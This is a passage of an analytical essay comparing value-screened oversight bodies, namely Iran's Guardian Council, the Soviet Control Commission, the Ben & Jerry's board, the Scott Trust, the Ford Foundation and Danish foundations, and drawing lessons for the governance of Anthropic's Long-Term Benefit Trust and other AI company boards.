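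The institutions survived him. PressTV's *Confrontation will continue until US stops bullying, accepts Iran’s legitimate demands* (2026) reported that the Assembly was still issuing statements about the conflict with the United States in August. That month a close ally of the new Leader became secretary of the country's main security council, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role?* (2026). The Leader stayed out of sight. In September a newspaper linked to the Guards suggested that he might remain in hiding, according to AGSI's *With Mojtaba in Occultation, Qalibaf and Rezaei Articulate Iran’s Terms*.

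On 29 November 2026 Iran's parliament voted to let people who are not clerics run the intelligence ministry, as Libnanews' *Iran : le Parlement vote l’ouverture du ministère du Renseignement aux non-clercs* (2026) reported. The bill, which still needs the Guardian Council's approval, would also create a post for a representative of the Leader. It would therefore replace some screening of the minister's values with monitoring by the Leader's representative.

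### What the Council's defenders can claim

Defenders of the Council can reply that its job was never to reflect public opinion. The constitution's drafters created it because they feared that an elected majority might dismantle the Islamic Republic. Nearly half a century later, the Islamic Republic still exists, has kept its parliament subordinate to religious law, and has replaced its Leader twice under constitutional rules, the second time during a war. Lob thought the succession procedure itself mattered to the regime's survival, because following the precedent of 1989 would signal continuity to enemies at home and abroad.

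This is a serious argument, and disliking what the Council preserved is not a good reason to call it a failure. But it is hard to know how much the Council helped the regime survive, because the state also had the Revolutionary Guards, oil revenue and a willingness to shoot protesters. With all three, the regime might have lasted as long with a weaker Council.

The Council was also meant to protect the whole constitution, which bases the Assembly's authority on the people's votes, and it has done much worse at that. Turnout in the parliamentary election held alongside the Assembly vote in 2024 was officially 41 per cent, lower than in any previous parliamentary election in the republic, and Abdi reported that many Iranian journalists and analysts thought even that figure was too high. An AI company's oversight board can make the same mistake if it defends the part of the company's mission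 its members care about most and neglects the rest.

### The Soviet party's watchmen

By 1920 many Russian communists resented the privileges and high-handed behaviour of party officials, and in September a party conference agreed to set up the Central Control Commission to hear their grievances. The following March, a party congress told the Commission to combat bureaucratic behaviour, careerism and the abuse of office, but also rumours that damaged the party's unity and authority. The Commission therefore had to protect ordinary members from their leaders and the party from its critics, and these aims could easily conflict.

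Delegates to the party congress elected the Commission's members from people with long party service and good reputations. Members could not sit on the Central Committee, which led the party between congresses. Party committees had to carry out the Commission's decisions and could not cancel them. If a committee and the Commission still disagreed after a joint meeting, the next congress would decide. This was a strong design by the standards of many modern oversight boards.

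Vladimir Lenin wanted to strengthen the Commission further. In two articles written in early 1923, while seriously ill, he proposed adding 75 to 100 workers and peasants to it and merging it with a state inspectorate that he considered useless. The new members would have to pass the same party checks as members of the Central Committee. The inspectorate's staff would need recommendations from several communists and would take tests on how the state worked and how to run an office. Some of the Commission's members would attend meetings of the Politburo, the small group that ran the party from day to day, and check its documents. Lenin wrote that nobody's authority, including that of the General Secretary, Joseph Stalin, should stop them from asking questions.

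Lenin planned to use both methods by giving carefully chosen people a right to see documents. But the Commission's members still depended on the party congress for election, and Stalin was gaining control of who attended it. His office influenced the appointment of local party secretaries, who influenced the choice of delegates. The delegates elected both the Commission and the Central Committee, which kept Stalin in his post. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power. This loop had the same flaw as Iran's, although no law required it.

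The party congress adopted part of the plan in April 1923, a month after a stroke ended Lenin's career. It enlarged the Commission to 50 members and merged it with the inspectorate. The Commission's new chairman, Valerian Kuibyshev, had been one of Stalin's deputies in the party's central office.

Much of the Commission's work was routine. As intended, it disciplined members for drunkenness, theft and abuse of their positions. An important test of whether it would stand up to the leadership came in October 1923. Leon Trotsky and, separately, a group of 46 prominent communists protested that officials chosen from above had replaced elected ones and that members were afraid to speak freely. The Commission had been set up to fight such abuses, but its members joined the Central Committee in a special session that condemned the critics by 102 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions.

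The enlargement also weakened a safeguard. Since 1921, expelling someone from the Central Committee between congresses had required a two-thirds vote at a joint meeting of its full members, its candidate members and the Commission. In 1921 the Central Committee had 25 full members and 15 candidates, while the Commission had 7 members, or 15 per cent of the total. After the congress of December 1925, the Central Committee had 63 full members and 43 candidates, while the Commission had 163 members, or 61 per cent of the total. If everyone attended and the Commission voted together, a leader who controlled it would have needed the votes of only 17 of the Central Committee's 106 members and candidates to expel an opponent.

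Lenin had wanted to add members to the Commission so that they could resist the leadership, but the larger Commission gave the leadership more votes. Joint meetings of the Commission and the Central Committee removed Trotsky and his ally Grigory Zinoviev from the Politburo in 1926 and from the Central Committee itself in October 1927, and the two bodies expelled both men from the party that November. Adding seats to an AI company's oversight board likewise helps only if the people under review don't control the appointments.

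Some of the Commission's members were surely afraid or ambitious, but others probably believed that a divided party would lose power and the revolution with it. Protecting unity had been part of their job since 1921, so they did not simply betray their purpose. Selecting committed communists could not have prevented what they did, because there were committed communists on both sides of the dispute. The same could happen on the board of an AI company whose mission is to develop AI both safely and for everyone's benefit, because screening members for commitment to the mission will not determine which part they put first.

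### How the Commission lost its independence

Commission members were still formally barred from sitting on the Central Committee, but ambitious members could get around the ban by holding the posts one after the other. Kuibyshev gave up his Central Committee seat when he became chairman of the Commission. He joined the Politburo in 1927, after leaving the Commission. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, another ally of Stalin, succeeded him as chairman and joined the Politburo in 1930. The prospect of such a move gave the Commission's members a reason to treat the leadership gently. Barring them from returning to the Central Committee for some years would have weakened that incentive.

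By 1932 the Commission was punishing people for doing its original job. Martemyan Ryutin, a former party official in Moscow, secretly circulated a long attack on Stalin's rule that called for his removal. The Commission expelled more than 20 people connected with the document, including some who had only read it and not reported it.

In 1934 a party congress abolished the Commission and replaced it with a new one under the Central Committee, so the overseers now answered to the leaders they oversaw. Nikolai Yezhov, who became head of the new commission in 1935, later ran the secret police during the mass executions of 1937 and 1938. The next head, Andrei Andreyev, held the post from 1939 to 1952 while also sitting on the Politburo, a combination the original rules would have forbidden.

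Colleagues called Aron Solts, one of the old Commission's best-known members, the conscience of the party. At a public meeting in 1937, he demanded an investigation of Andrei Vyshinsky, the state's chief prosecutor. The authorities later confined Solts to a psychiatric hospital. He was probably still the committed overseer the party had once wanted, but he no longer had an independent body behind him, and his demand failed.

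The two bodies decayed in different ways. Iran's Council became entrenched, keeping much the same outlook and some of the same members for decades. Stalin captured the Soviet Commission, whose members had little security. Each body depended on a leader who could influence its membership, but Iran's leaders had a lasting use for a separate vetting body, whereas Stalin needed one only until he had defeated his rivals.

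The Chinese Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates corruption and disloyalty among party members, is a modern counterpart. Its inspectors are vetted party members, but some have taken bribes to drop cases or leak information. In 2014 the commission created an internal office to investigate its inspectors. By early 2017 the commission reported that the party had punished about 7,900 inspectors across the country since late 2012, and that 17 officials at its own headquarters had come under investigation. So even a party that places great weight on loyalty does not rely on vetting alone. The figures don't show how many corrupt inspectors escaped, or whether those caught were the worst. The internal office also answers to the same leaders as the inspectors, so it is much better placed to catch inspectors who take bribes than to stop a leader from using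 inspectors against rivals.

### How much two failures can prove

Critics of value screening cite Iran and the Soviet Union because both turned out badly by most readers' standards. Choosing cases by their bad outcomes is a poor way to estimate how often vetting fails. Suppose that 30 of 100 bodies that screen for values become entrenched, and so do 30 of 100 bodies that don't. Someone who studied only the 30 entrenched bodies that screen would find a value screen in every one and might blame it, even though screening made no difference.

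Screening for political values does not have to produce a closed loop, as Germany shows. Its constitution lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order. The court banned two parties in the 1950s, but in 2017 it declined to ban a far-right party that it considered too weak to succeed. Electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority in one of the two chambers of parliament, so the parties the court judges can't fill it by themselves. Judges serve a single term of up to twelve years, so they don't have to worry about reappointment.

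The two states also differ from an AI company in ways that weaken the comparison. Neither Iran nor the Soviet Union had independent courts or a free press that could have exposed the guardians' misconduct. A purged communist could lose his job, his home and eventually his life. An AI company's trustees have no police, and a director they reject can work elsewhere. Charitable and corporate trusts are a closer comparison because they choose members for their commitment but cannot imprison anyone.

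These differences make it unwise to apply any rate of failure from these states to AI companies. The mechanisms of failure apply better, because they don't depend on police. A board with the right to interpret its own charter can widen its powers, as the Guardian Council did in 1991. A chief executive who influences the appointment of new members can benefit from enlarging a board, as Stalin did after 1923. Lawyers can look for both weaknesses in a company's documents before anything goes wrong.

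Judgements about purpose are harder to transfer. Many readers reject the rule of clerics or of a single party, and may be glad when a body committed to either abandons that purpose. They might call the Guardian Council's rigidity a failure while praising a court that defended free speech just as rigidly. It is fairer to judge whether a body stayed faithful to its purpose separately from whether the purpose was good. The same distinction matters for AI oversight, because people who agree that AI should be safe still disagree about how much delay safety is worth. A board that kept strictly to its founders' answer for 50 years could succeed by its own standard and still be a serious problem for everyone else.

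## Trusts and boards charged with keeping a company's mission

Some founders put a trust or a special board over their company to keep it to its purpose after they sell it or die. Like Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board, these bodies are private and oversee a business that needs money. If the business ignores them, they can rely only on what they own, their rights under contract and what a court will enforce.

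### What the Ben & Jerry's board could do

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had built the company around social causes, and the sale came with unusual protections for that mission. The merger agreement, which Law Insider reproduces, created a board of eleven: seven independent directors, two chosen by an investment firm, one chosen by Unilever, and the chief executive. The independent directors served one-year terms with no limit on renewal, and a majority of them picked the candidates for their own seats. Unilever had to elect those candidates and could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to in writing.

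The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand. The directors whom the company later ousted say they used these powers to keep a Vermont factory open and to resist cheaper ingredients, in a court brief they filed jointly with the company's charitable foundation (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

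Unilever kept control of finance and operations and had the final say on the annual business plan. It could also replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of directors. The company had to give money to charity every year, much of it to the foundation, but after ten years it could stop if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

Enforcement was the weakest part. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it violated the agreement. The agreement's text gives two named people that right only over matters such as staff benefits, the company's presence in Vermont and a fund for socially minded suppliers. Any director could sue over an improper removal or appointment, but the clause gives directors no similar right over the social mission.

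### From the West Bank to the Magnum spin-off

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman, and Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal (Fortune, 2022). The two sides settled in December 2022. According to the directors' brief, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay millions of dollars to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

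The directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They say it blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, threatened to dismantle the board, and later blocked a post on President Trump's inauguration. They also allege that a senior executive told Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, "You need to fix your board", and that Unilever pushed Stever out in 2025 for cooperating with the directors. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

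By then Unilever was preparing to spin off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Storyboard18 reported that Ben & Jerry's brought in 1.8 per cent of Unilever's turnover but nearly 14 per cent of Magnum's. A boycott that would hardly have affected Unilever could therefore do Magnum real harm. For the same reason, investors in an AI company may be less patient with its trustees once much of the revenue comes from a single model that the trustees might delay.

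The spin-off took effect on 6 December 2025. Nine days later Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year term limit and ousted the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, a director since 2007, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. The limit counted years directors had already served, so it also forced out two others. Three more had until 23 December to complete training, accept the new rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). By late January six of the eight sitting directors had gone. Both remaining directors had links to the parent company or to Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

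In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The judge ruled that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*), but acknowledged that this fit poorly with the authority the agreement gave the board. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments continue.

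Days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement, according to Wells-Spackman (2026) in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. At the start of December, the lawsuit was ongoing and the foundation expected to shut down by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Sales, meanwhile, were up 9 per cent for the year to date, according to Brady (2026) in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*.

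### Good governance or a purge

Magnum has a reasonable case for the rules. Ben & Jerry's said the rules matched its parent's policies and standard governance codes, and a nine-year limit is ordinary. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years' service as a possible reason to doubt a director's independence. Mittal had served for 18 years on a body that chose its own members, and term limits exist to prevent that kind of entrenchment.

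Magnum has also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. If the accusation is true, it exposes a flaw in the agreement. Only Mittal's fellow independent directors could have asked for her removal, so an abusive chair with enough allies on the board could have stayed indefinitely.

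Magnum argued in court that it had not removed any directors, but that they had become ineligible, some by serving too long and others, including Mittal, through misconduct or breaches of policy (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, 2026). The directors reply that disqualifying them amounts to removing them. The merger agreement does bar "ineligible" directors, but it defines them only as people who sat on the board in April 2000 and tried to obstruct the sale. Magnum therefore has to rely on its new bylaws, and the court has not yet decided whether an owner can use a bylaw to withdraw a protection it granted by contract.

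Even if the rules are lawful, the way Magnum introduced them makes them look like a way to remove critics. Magnum, the company under oversight, wrote them while the same directors were suing it, then applied them to past service. A limit that counted service only from December 2025 would have let Mittal stay until 2034, which may be too long. But Magnum could have spread the departures over several years and let the remaining independent directors choose the replacements. Instead, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation, it changed the rules so that the board could meet with no independent directors present, and it refused to seat a long-serving employee whom the directors had nominated. The term limit also accounts for only three of the six departures.

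*Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have backgrounds in social justice, civil rights and free speech. They could be as committed as the people they replaced, and both groups might well pass a screen for values. But the new directors owe their seats to the company they are meant to restrain, and nobody will know how much that matters until they want to say something that Magnum wants to suppress.

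Mittal may have behaved badly, and Magnum may also have wanted to silence her. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides could have ruled on her conduct without ruling on Gaza, but the agreement did not provide for one.

### The Scott Trust

C. P. Scott edited the Manchester Guardian, now the Guardian, for 57 years and came to own it. He died in 1932, and his son Edward, who had succeeded him as editor, drowned less than four months later. Another set of death duties might have forced the family to sell. In 1936 John, the surviving son in the business, gave his shares to a trust whose purpose is to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity.

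The Scott Trust chooses its own members, and its board includes the Guardian's editor and one of the paper's journalists. The trust appoints the editor and by tradition instructs them only to carry on the paper as before. Like the Ben & Jerry's directors, its members have a mission to protect and wide freedom to interpret it. But the trust owns the business, so no parent company can rewrite its rules.

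In 1966 Laurence Scott, who chaired the company, wanted to merge the struggling Guardian with The Times. His cousin Richard Scott, who chaired the trust, opposed the merger, as did the editor, and it never happened. The trust's ownership of the company mattered here, because a board with only advisory powers might have been overruled.

The Guardian has often lost money, and its parent company's more profitable businesses, such as the Manchester Evening News and the car-sales magazine Auto Trader, covered its losses for decades. In 2014 the parent company sold its remaining stake in Auto Trader's owner for about £600 million. By 2024 the trust's investment fund was worth about £1.3 billion, and the group was spending roughly £37 million a year more than it took in. At that rate the fund would last about 35 years even if it earned nothing.

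The Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian, became a limited company in 2008. English law restricts how long a private trust can last, while a company can last indefinitely. The new company's constitution kept the trust's purpose and barred dividends. But the change weakened the legal protection for that purpose, because the terms of a trust bind trustees more strictly than a company's stated aims bind its directors. A company can also normally amend its constitution with 75 per cent of its shareholders' votes, unless the constitution makes that harder. The Guardian's independence therefore depends partly on how the constitution is drafted and partly on the character of the people the trust selects.

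The limits of the trust's purpose became clear when it sold the Observer, a Sunday newspaper the Guardian had bought in 1993. In December 2024 journalists at both papers held two 48-hour strikes against a sale to Tortoise Media, a much younger and smaller company. The trust approved the deal between the strikes. It took a 9 per cent stake in Tortoise and argued that new investment would give the Observer a better future. Many staff thought the trust existed to protect both papers from such a sale.

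The trust's stated purpose names only the Guardian, so on a strict reading it could sell the Observer to strengthen its main paper. Staff still had reason to feel betrayed, because the trust had owned the Observer for three decades and they had assumed the trust would protect it. A mission statement that names one product or aim protects everything else the company does much less.

### Who can say that a purpose has drifted

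The Guardian's staff and trustees disagreed about what the trust was for. Henry Ford II had a similar dispute with the Ford Foundation, which his father, Edsel, had created in 1936. Ford, a trustee since 1943, resigned in December 1976. In his letter, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that this was hard to detect in its work or in the universities it supported. McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, did not expect one letter to change its course.

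Ford's complaint carried weight because he was the founder's son and had helped to run the foundation for 33 years, though those years also made him partly responsible for what it had become. The founder, Edsel Ford, had died in 1943, so nobody could ask him what he had wanted. The other trustees had the legal authority to settle the question, but they were the people Ford was criticising.

The charter did not support him either. It commits the foundation to scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare and does not mention capitalism. The foundation had probably drifted from the outlook of the family that funded it, since few industrialists of the 1930s would have expected their money to pay for civil rights lawsuits, but it had not clearly drifted from its written purpose. Founders who want to preserve a particular belief need to write it down, though it may look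 foolish or harmful 40 years later.

The foundation could ignore Ford because it had sold the last of its shares in the car company by 1974, and neither the company nor the family could cut off its income. It could have ignored him just as easily if he had been right. By resigning, Ford won publicity for his view but gave up his vote, and no member of the family sat on the board again until 2019.

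The Ben & Jerry's agreement dealt with this problem better. It required the board to preserve the company's historical social mission but allowed the mission's objectives to "evolve from time to time" in keeping with it. It was therefore up to the board to judge whether a statement on Gaza was a natural extension of the founders' peace campaigning or a departure from it. But the board had no secure way to enforce its judgement.

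### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark offers better evidence of how such bodies usually fare than three famous disputes do, because foundations control many of its companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A Danish industrial foundation is a nonprofit with no owners. The founder gives it a controlling stake in a company and cannot take the stake back, and in many foundations the board chooses its own successors. Companies controlled this way are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares.

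Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these firms with several co-authors. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did and replaced managers less often, and that their companies were more likely to survive. An often-quoted figure from this research is that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of others. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Rose found that listed companies with foundation owners had returns at least as good as those of other listed companies, which is surprising because foundation board members don't get rich if the company does well.

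Much of the gap in survival could come from selection, since founders rarely set up a foundation for a failing business. Suppose that foundation ownership has no effect on survival, and that half of all new firms are sturdy, with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and half are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance. After 20 years, 87 per cent of the surviving firms will be sturdy. If some founders then hand their firms to foundations, those firms will have a 58 per cent chance of lasting another 40 years, compared with 34 per cent for a new firm. Comparing firms of the same age would remove this error, but a founder may also know things about the firm's prospects that don't appear in its accounts.

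It is also unclear whether slow turnover of managers is a virtue. Turnover is low when a patient owner gives managers time to carry out long projects, but also when a complacent owner leaves poor managers in place. Foundations can push for new leadership when they want to. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about 77 per cent of the votes in Novo Nordisk, pressed for a new chief executive after the share price had fallen steeply. Later that year it disagreed with the company's board over how many directors to replace. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as chair of the company.

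Research by Hansmann and Thomsen suggests a risk in that last step. They studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies did better when the foundation's board and the company's managers were more separate, for example because fewer people held both roles. The link may not be causal, since better-run groups may choose to keep the two apart. But it makes sense that people who help make a decision are poorly placed to review it.

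### Money, powers and an outside supervisor

The table compares the four cases on the features that seem most likely to explain why some of these bodies lasted.

| Body | Source of funds | Power over the business | Outside supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board | The parent company | A contractual right to block some decisions | A court, for a narrow set of claims |
| Scott Trust | Its own investments | Full ownership | No dedicated supervisor |
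| Ford Foundation | Its own investments | None since it sold its shares | Tax authorities and state attorneys general |
| Danish industrial foundations | Dividends and reserves | Usually a majority of the votes | A government authority |

Having its own money seems to help an oversight body most. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years, but charities usually give away most of their income as grants, and the foundation had little left when the payments stopped. It also lost its office, and Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reported that only a favourable court ruling would save it. If Unilever had put $50 million into an endowment in 2000, a 4 per cent return would have produced $2 million a year that no later owner could have stopped.

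The power to protect a company's mission lasts longer when it comes with ownership. The Scott Trust and the Danish foundations can replace a board that defies them, while the Ben & Jerry's directors, who relied on a contract, had to persuade a judge that they were entitled to sue. A contract can still work, but it needs to state who may enforce each promise, who pays for the lawsuit, and whether the owner may change the rules on eligibility.

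The case for an outside supervisor is less certain, because the Scott Trust has lasted for 90 years without a dedicated one. Its members have had the money and the will to keep the Guardian going, but if they lost interest, few people could make them change course. In Denmark, a foundation's board needs official consent to change the charter, and the authorities can remove members for serious misconduct. A supervisor of that kind could have heard the charges against Mittal and decided whether a new term limit should apply to sitting directors. But it could not have settled Henry Ford's complaint, because his father's charter was too broad for any official to find that the foundation had broken it.

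## Oversight bodies created by AI and platform companies

The Scott Trust could protect the Guardian because it owned the business and had its own money. The oversight bodies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have less ownership or financial independence. Anthropic's trust picks most of the company's directors but has no share in its profits. OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and can halt a release. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but Meta funds it.

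Anthropic relies most on choosing the right people, and Meta relies most on procedure. OpenAI started with an approach close to Anthropic's and added more rules after its board lost a dispute with the chief executive in 2023.

### Who has sat on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in 2023. It wanted people with "thoughtfulness, strong character" and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. It chose Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and anti-poverty charities; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined OpenAI's nonprofit; and Zach Robinson, interim head of a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

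Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post in AI safety. That left the trust with three members until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, followed in January 2026. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. By then Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five members still serving.

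The five-seat model assumed one departure a year, but five trustees left in the trust's first three years. At that pace, a body that judges candidates correctly 70 per cent of the time would keep a committed majority for about 13 years on average, instead of 21.

The newer trustees have more experience running or advising large public institutions, and fewer of them come from the circles that first worried about AI. Shah defended this direction in a statement from Anthropic when Cuéllar joined, saying the trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. When Bernanke joined, Shah told Anthropic that the standard for trustees was "expertise, independence, and sound judgment."

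There is a good case for appointing people like Bernanke. The trust now oversees one of the world's most valuable companies, and he has run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions while politicians attacked it. His conduct under pressure is also on the public record, which is rare among candidates for such posts. At this stage of his career, he needs little that the company can offer.

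The less favourable reading is that the trust has lost the knowledge it most needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Yet none of the four trustees serving at the time had made a career in it.

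Institutional experience helps trustees notice when an executive is misleading them, but it doesn't help them much to judge whether a warning from the company's safety researchers is serious. They could ask the directors they appoint for technical advice, but those directors have similar backgrounds. In October 2026 the directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The trustees and these directors therefore depend on other people to explain the technology, and the best-informed of those people work for Anthropic.

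A trustee who wants an executive job at the company has a reason to please its executives, like a central banker who hopes to return to finance. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Cuéllar left the trust in August, about seven months after joining, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee. A waiting period before trustees take such jobs would help, though it would put off some candidates.

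### Control of the board after the stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. It now has five classes of share, and their voting rights differ greatly.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, along with founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
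| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, as its lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven, though one of those four seats carries an additional approval requirement, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The general vote fills the other three seats, so the founders decide who gets them.

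The trust had the right to choose a majority of the directors, but its choices did not always make up a majority of the board. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 brought its directors to four, but Jay Kreps, a software executive it had chosen earlier, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others even if they all agreed, though the trust could have changed this by filling the seat.

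Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. Their one-year terms are a weak check because the trustees themselves can renew them without limit. They must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making appointments. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, so management has a chance to object before an appointment is final, though the notice requirement doesn't give it a veto. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to have only independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

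The founders' company is in effect a second body chosen for its values. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Their single Class F share has no claim on profits. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say in how the company votes it. This could be good for safety, since a founder who has given away most of a fortune has less to gain from a risky release. But founders who lost interest in the mission would also keep their votes.

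If most of the founders can't agree, their share splits the same way as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If each of the seven had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, it would take a little over 20 years on average for five to go.

After that, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election each year. KSL notes that companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. A hostile buyer at Anthropic would probably need two or three annual elections to win even the three seats that stockholders fill, and the trust would still control the other four. Staggered terms would also slow ordinary investors with a reasonable complaint about how the company was run.

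### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts of how secure the trust is have differed, partly because the trust agreement was private for three years. In 2023 Anthropic said that most changes to the trust would need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. But it had also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic defended these provisions by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting.

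The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

In October 2026 loops examined Anthropic's charter and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic made that agreement public later that month, as one of the exhibits listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz read the registration statement and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

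These accounts are compatible, because one document can grant a power that another doesn't mention. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's leaders and employees can overrule the trust, and outside investors are no longer the main threat to it. The trust would be well protected against a shareholder who wants faster profits, but less so against a popular chief executive.

Founders who wanted to remove a cautious trust would have to persuade the employees, which could still be a real safeguard. Many employees joined because they were worried about AI, and in late 2026 many doubted that the company could safely release its strongest models. But employees who leave for a rival lose their voting stock, so if many resigned over safety, the more contented staff could end up with a larger share of the employee vote.

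The law also lets some outside stockholders sue the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, even if the trust's stock passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Under Delaware law, stockholders in a private company need 2 per cent of the shares to sue directors for failing to strike this balance. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, that would have been a stake of about $19 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83.

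Listing therefore made it far easier to bring a case, but not much easier to win one. Courts generally accept a board's decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a conclusion a sensible person could have reached. A board that weighed the dangers of a model and released it anyway would usually pass this test.

### Whether the trust can stop a decision

Accounts also conflict over whether the trust can block Anthropic's decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important ones. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

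The difference probably depends on what counts as blocking. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees then had a real but indirect power to block the action, by lobbying the directors they had elected or replacing them with people who would vote no. If a company planned to release a model in three days, the trustees would have to hear about it, agree that it was dangerous, and find directors willing to stop it, and the decision would have to come before the board.

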